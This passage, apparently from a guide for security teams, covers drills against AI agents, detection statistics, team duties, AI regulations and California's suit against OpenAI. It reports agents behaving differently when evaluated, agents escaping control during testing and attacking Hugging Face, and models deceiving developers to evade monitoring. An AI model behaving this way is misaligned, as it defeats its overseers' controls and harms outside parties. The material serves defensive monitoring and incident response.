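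If the agent ignores the ticket, the controller can make the same call with the agent's credentials to test everything after that point. The ticket should also look ordinary, because the six agencies warn that agents may behave differently when somebody is evaluating them.

Use of a decoy is one of the easiest things to detect, so other drills should test the sequence rules and the baselines. In these, the test agent should send invented customer records to a server that the organisation controls, or copy a few records a day for several weeks.

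### What 20 successful trials show

Suppose the SOC detects the planted event in 20 trials out of 20. If its true miss rate is *m* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* detections in *n* trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%*

In other words, a SOC that misses one attack in seven would still pass all 20 trials about one time in 20.

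| Result | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 detections in 20 trials | 14% |
| 19 detections in 20 trials | 22% |
| 59 detections in 59 trials | 5% |
| 299 detections in 299 trials | 1% |

The same arithmetic limits what a team can learn about slow responses from a few drills. If it runs 20 drills, there is a 36% chance that all of them will be faster than the true 95th percentile response time. The team would need 59 drills to be 95% confident that at least one would be that slow or slower.

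Trials are often less independent than the formula assumes. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, notes that an agent can take different actions from the same starting point. One run per attack is therefore too few, but 20 runs of one attack provide little evidence about other attacks. Suppose the 20 trials consist of four attacks run five times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the attack. The team then has only four independent results, and the true miss rate across all such attacks could be as high as 53%.

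Few organisations could run 299 full drills that each wake an analyst. They can instead run hundreds of automated tests that stop once the alert appears, and save full drills for measuring how well people respond and containment works. Twelve monthly drills without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 22%, so the details of each failure are more useful than the pass rate.

Test results also go out of date. Mirto and colleagues classed only 14 of the 262 papers as mainly about whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time, compared with 105 about behaviour in general. One person screened the papers and the review did not include a quality assessment, so the counts show only which topics researchers have published on. Because there is little research on how long test results stay valid, the safest course is to repeat the automated tests whenever the model, tools,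 permissions or detection rules change.

### Who does what

The expired credential in Saturday's drill belonged to a script that the SOC used and the identity team maintained. Unless somebody has divided the work in writing, each team can reasonably assume that the other was checking it. The example organisation could divide it like this:

| Team | Before an incident | During an incident | Measures it answers for |
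|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Writes detection rules and maintains the playbook | Triages alerts, stops agents and leads the response | Detection rate, false alerts, time to contain, alerts closed without review |
| Team that builds the agents | Connects each agent to logging and inline checks, and keeps its halt command working | Explains the trace and removes the cause | Tool calls recorded |
| Identity team | Gives each agent its own credentials and compares the registry with live accounts | Revokes credentials and confirms that old tokens have stopped working | Agents recorded, time until old tokens fail |
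| Business owner | Decides what the agent may do and how long it can be offline | Says whether the behaviour was expected and deals with affected customers | Accuracy of the registry entry |

The SOC is responsible for both missed attacks and false alerts, so it cannot improve one figure at another team's expense. Someone outside the SOC, such as an internal auditor, should choose the planted tests.

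At night, the on-call analyst should be able to pause any single agent, block its outgoing transfers and revoke its credentials without asking anyone. Wrongly pausing a support agent costs far less than waiting during a real theft, as the earlier break-even figures showed. The owner's night deputy is notified but cannot veto the pause. If the agent runs a critical service, the analyst switches to the fallback named in the registry. Stopping a whole fleet requires a second person, the SOC's duty manager, unless the conditions for an automatic stop already apply.

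The policy should also protect anyone who stops an agent in good faith, because an analyst who expects blame for a false alarm will hesitate. A written rule makes clear what authority staff have. Outsiders could not establish this for the OpenAI staff who let the ExploitGym run continue.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want policies to define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. They describe a case in which several agents each handle part of a payment approval and together produce a wrong result. Fragmented logs then make it hard to find the agent or design choice that caused the error. If one person owns the whole approval process, that person is accountable even if the technical cause is unclear.

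### One security team or two

On 1 May, the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), announced the six agencies' guidance, which advises organisations not to treat AI security as a standalone discipline. The agencies argue that AI risks are difficult to isolate because information flows constantly between AI and other systems. Existing practice in identity management, monitoring and incident response also applies to agents.

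The same guidance contains some of the best arguments for specialists. The agencies acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, that standards are immature, and that controls designed for people do not always suit agents. They also find that existing threat catalogues may miss attacks unique to agents, and that an agent's long reasoning and repetitive logs make useful signals hard to extract. An analyst trained to investigate stolen passwords may not know why an agent read a particular file, or whether a model-based monitor has interpreted the task incorrectly.

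A separate monitoring team would have those skills but would add a handover. The attack on support-agent-0417 appeared in the agent monitor, the identity provider and the EDR software, and two teams with separate queues might each have seen only part of it. A handover failed at OpenAI, where the significance of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders of detection and response.

Staffing is another obstacle. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

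For most organisations, the agencies' advice is therefore the better starting point, with a few specialists inside the SOC. These specialists could write the agent rules, tune the monitors and take difficult cases, while the ordinary on-call analyst keeps the authority to stop an agent. A company that trains its own models or runs thousands of experimental agents may need a full specialist team, but that team's alerts should still enter the SOC's queue.

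### Duties from outside

Most of the new AI rules on monitoring and incident reporting apply to companies that develop the largest models or to particular uses of AI. The table is current as of early December 2026. Its EU dates come from the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Rules | Who they cover | Status |
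|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and users of AI for listed purposes | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
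| Australian Government technical standard | Government agencies that use or explore agents | Current government rules, which do not bind private companies |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Voluntary, with deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

**EU rules for model developers.** Article 55 of the EU AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code extends tracking and reporting to a model's whole life, including the time before release. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is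 classed as a systemic risk, but calls its views on agents preliminary. The example organisation only rents its models, so Article 55 does not apply to it.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will matter to more organisations. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. The list therefore covers an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that answers support tickets. The Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use these systems will have to monitor them and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

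Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins gives the deadlines as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if it may have caused a death, and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, so a SOC can give notice before it finishes investigating. Draft guidance would also forbid providers from altering the system without telling the authorities if the change could affect later analysis. This is another reason for a playbook to save an agent's memory and context before anyone repairs the agent.

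California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The largest companies must also publish a framework for managing such risks.

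The Australian Government standard requires agencies to continuously monitor each AI agent and how it interacts with its environment. Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central layer that shows which agents are running, their risks and their costs. The monitoring rule doesn't specify methods or set a time limit for detection or containment. An agency could comply with a dashboard that nobody watches at night, so agencies still need drills to test their monitoring.

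The White House accord that six companies signed in September set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January, when the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force also told developers in October to report incidents.

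Older laws are more likely to apply to the example organisation. If a hijacked agent leaks customers' personal data in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation normally requires the organisation to notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The regulation also covers breaches that don't involve an agent, such as the theft of personal data on a laptop.

### California's suit against OpenAI

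On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies, missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and misleading the public with assurances of strict control and constant monitoring.

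OpenAI's account of the missing safeguards and early warnings supports some of the underlying facts. The court would still have to decide whether the company's conduct broke California's Unfair Competition Law or created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the public shares.

The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state contrasts this with 27 incidents the company had disclosed publicly. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about.

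The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size, the orders to change its practices could matter more than the penalties.

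An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. The case is undecided, and the complaint contains only the state's side.
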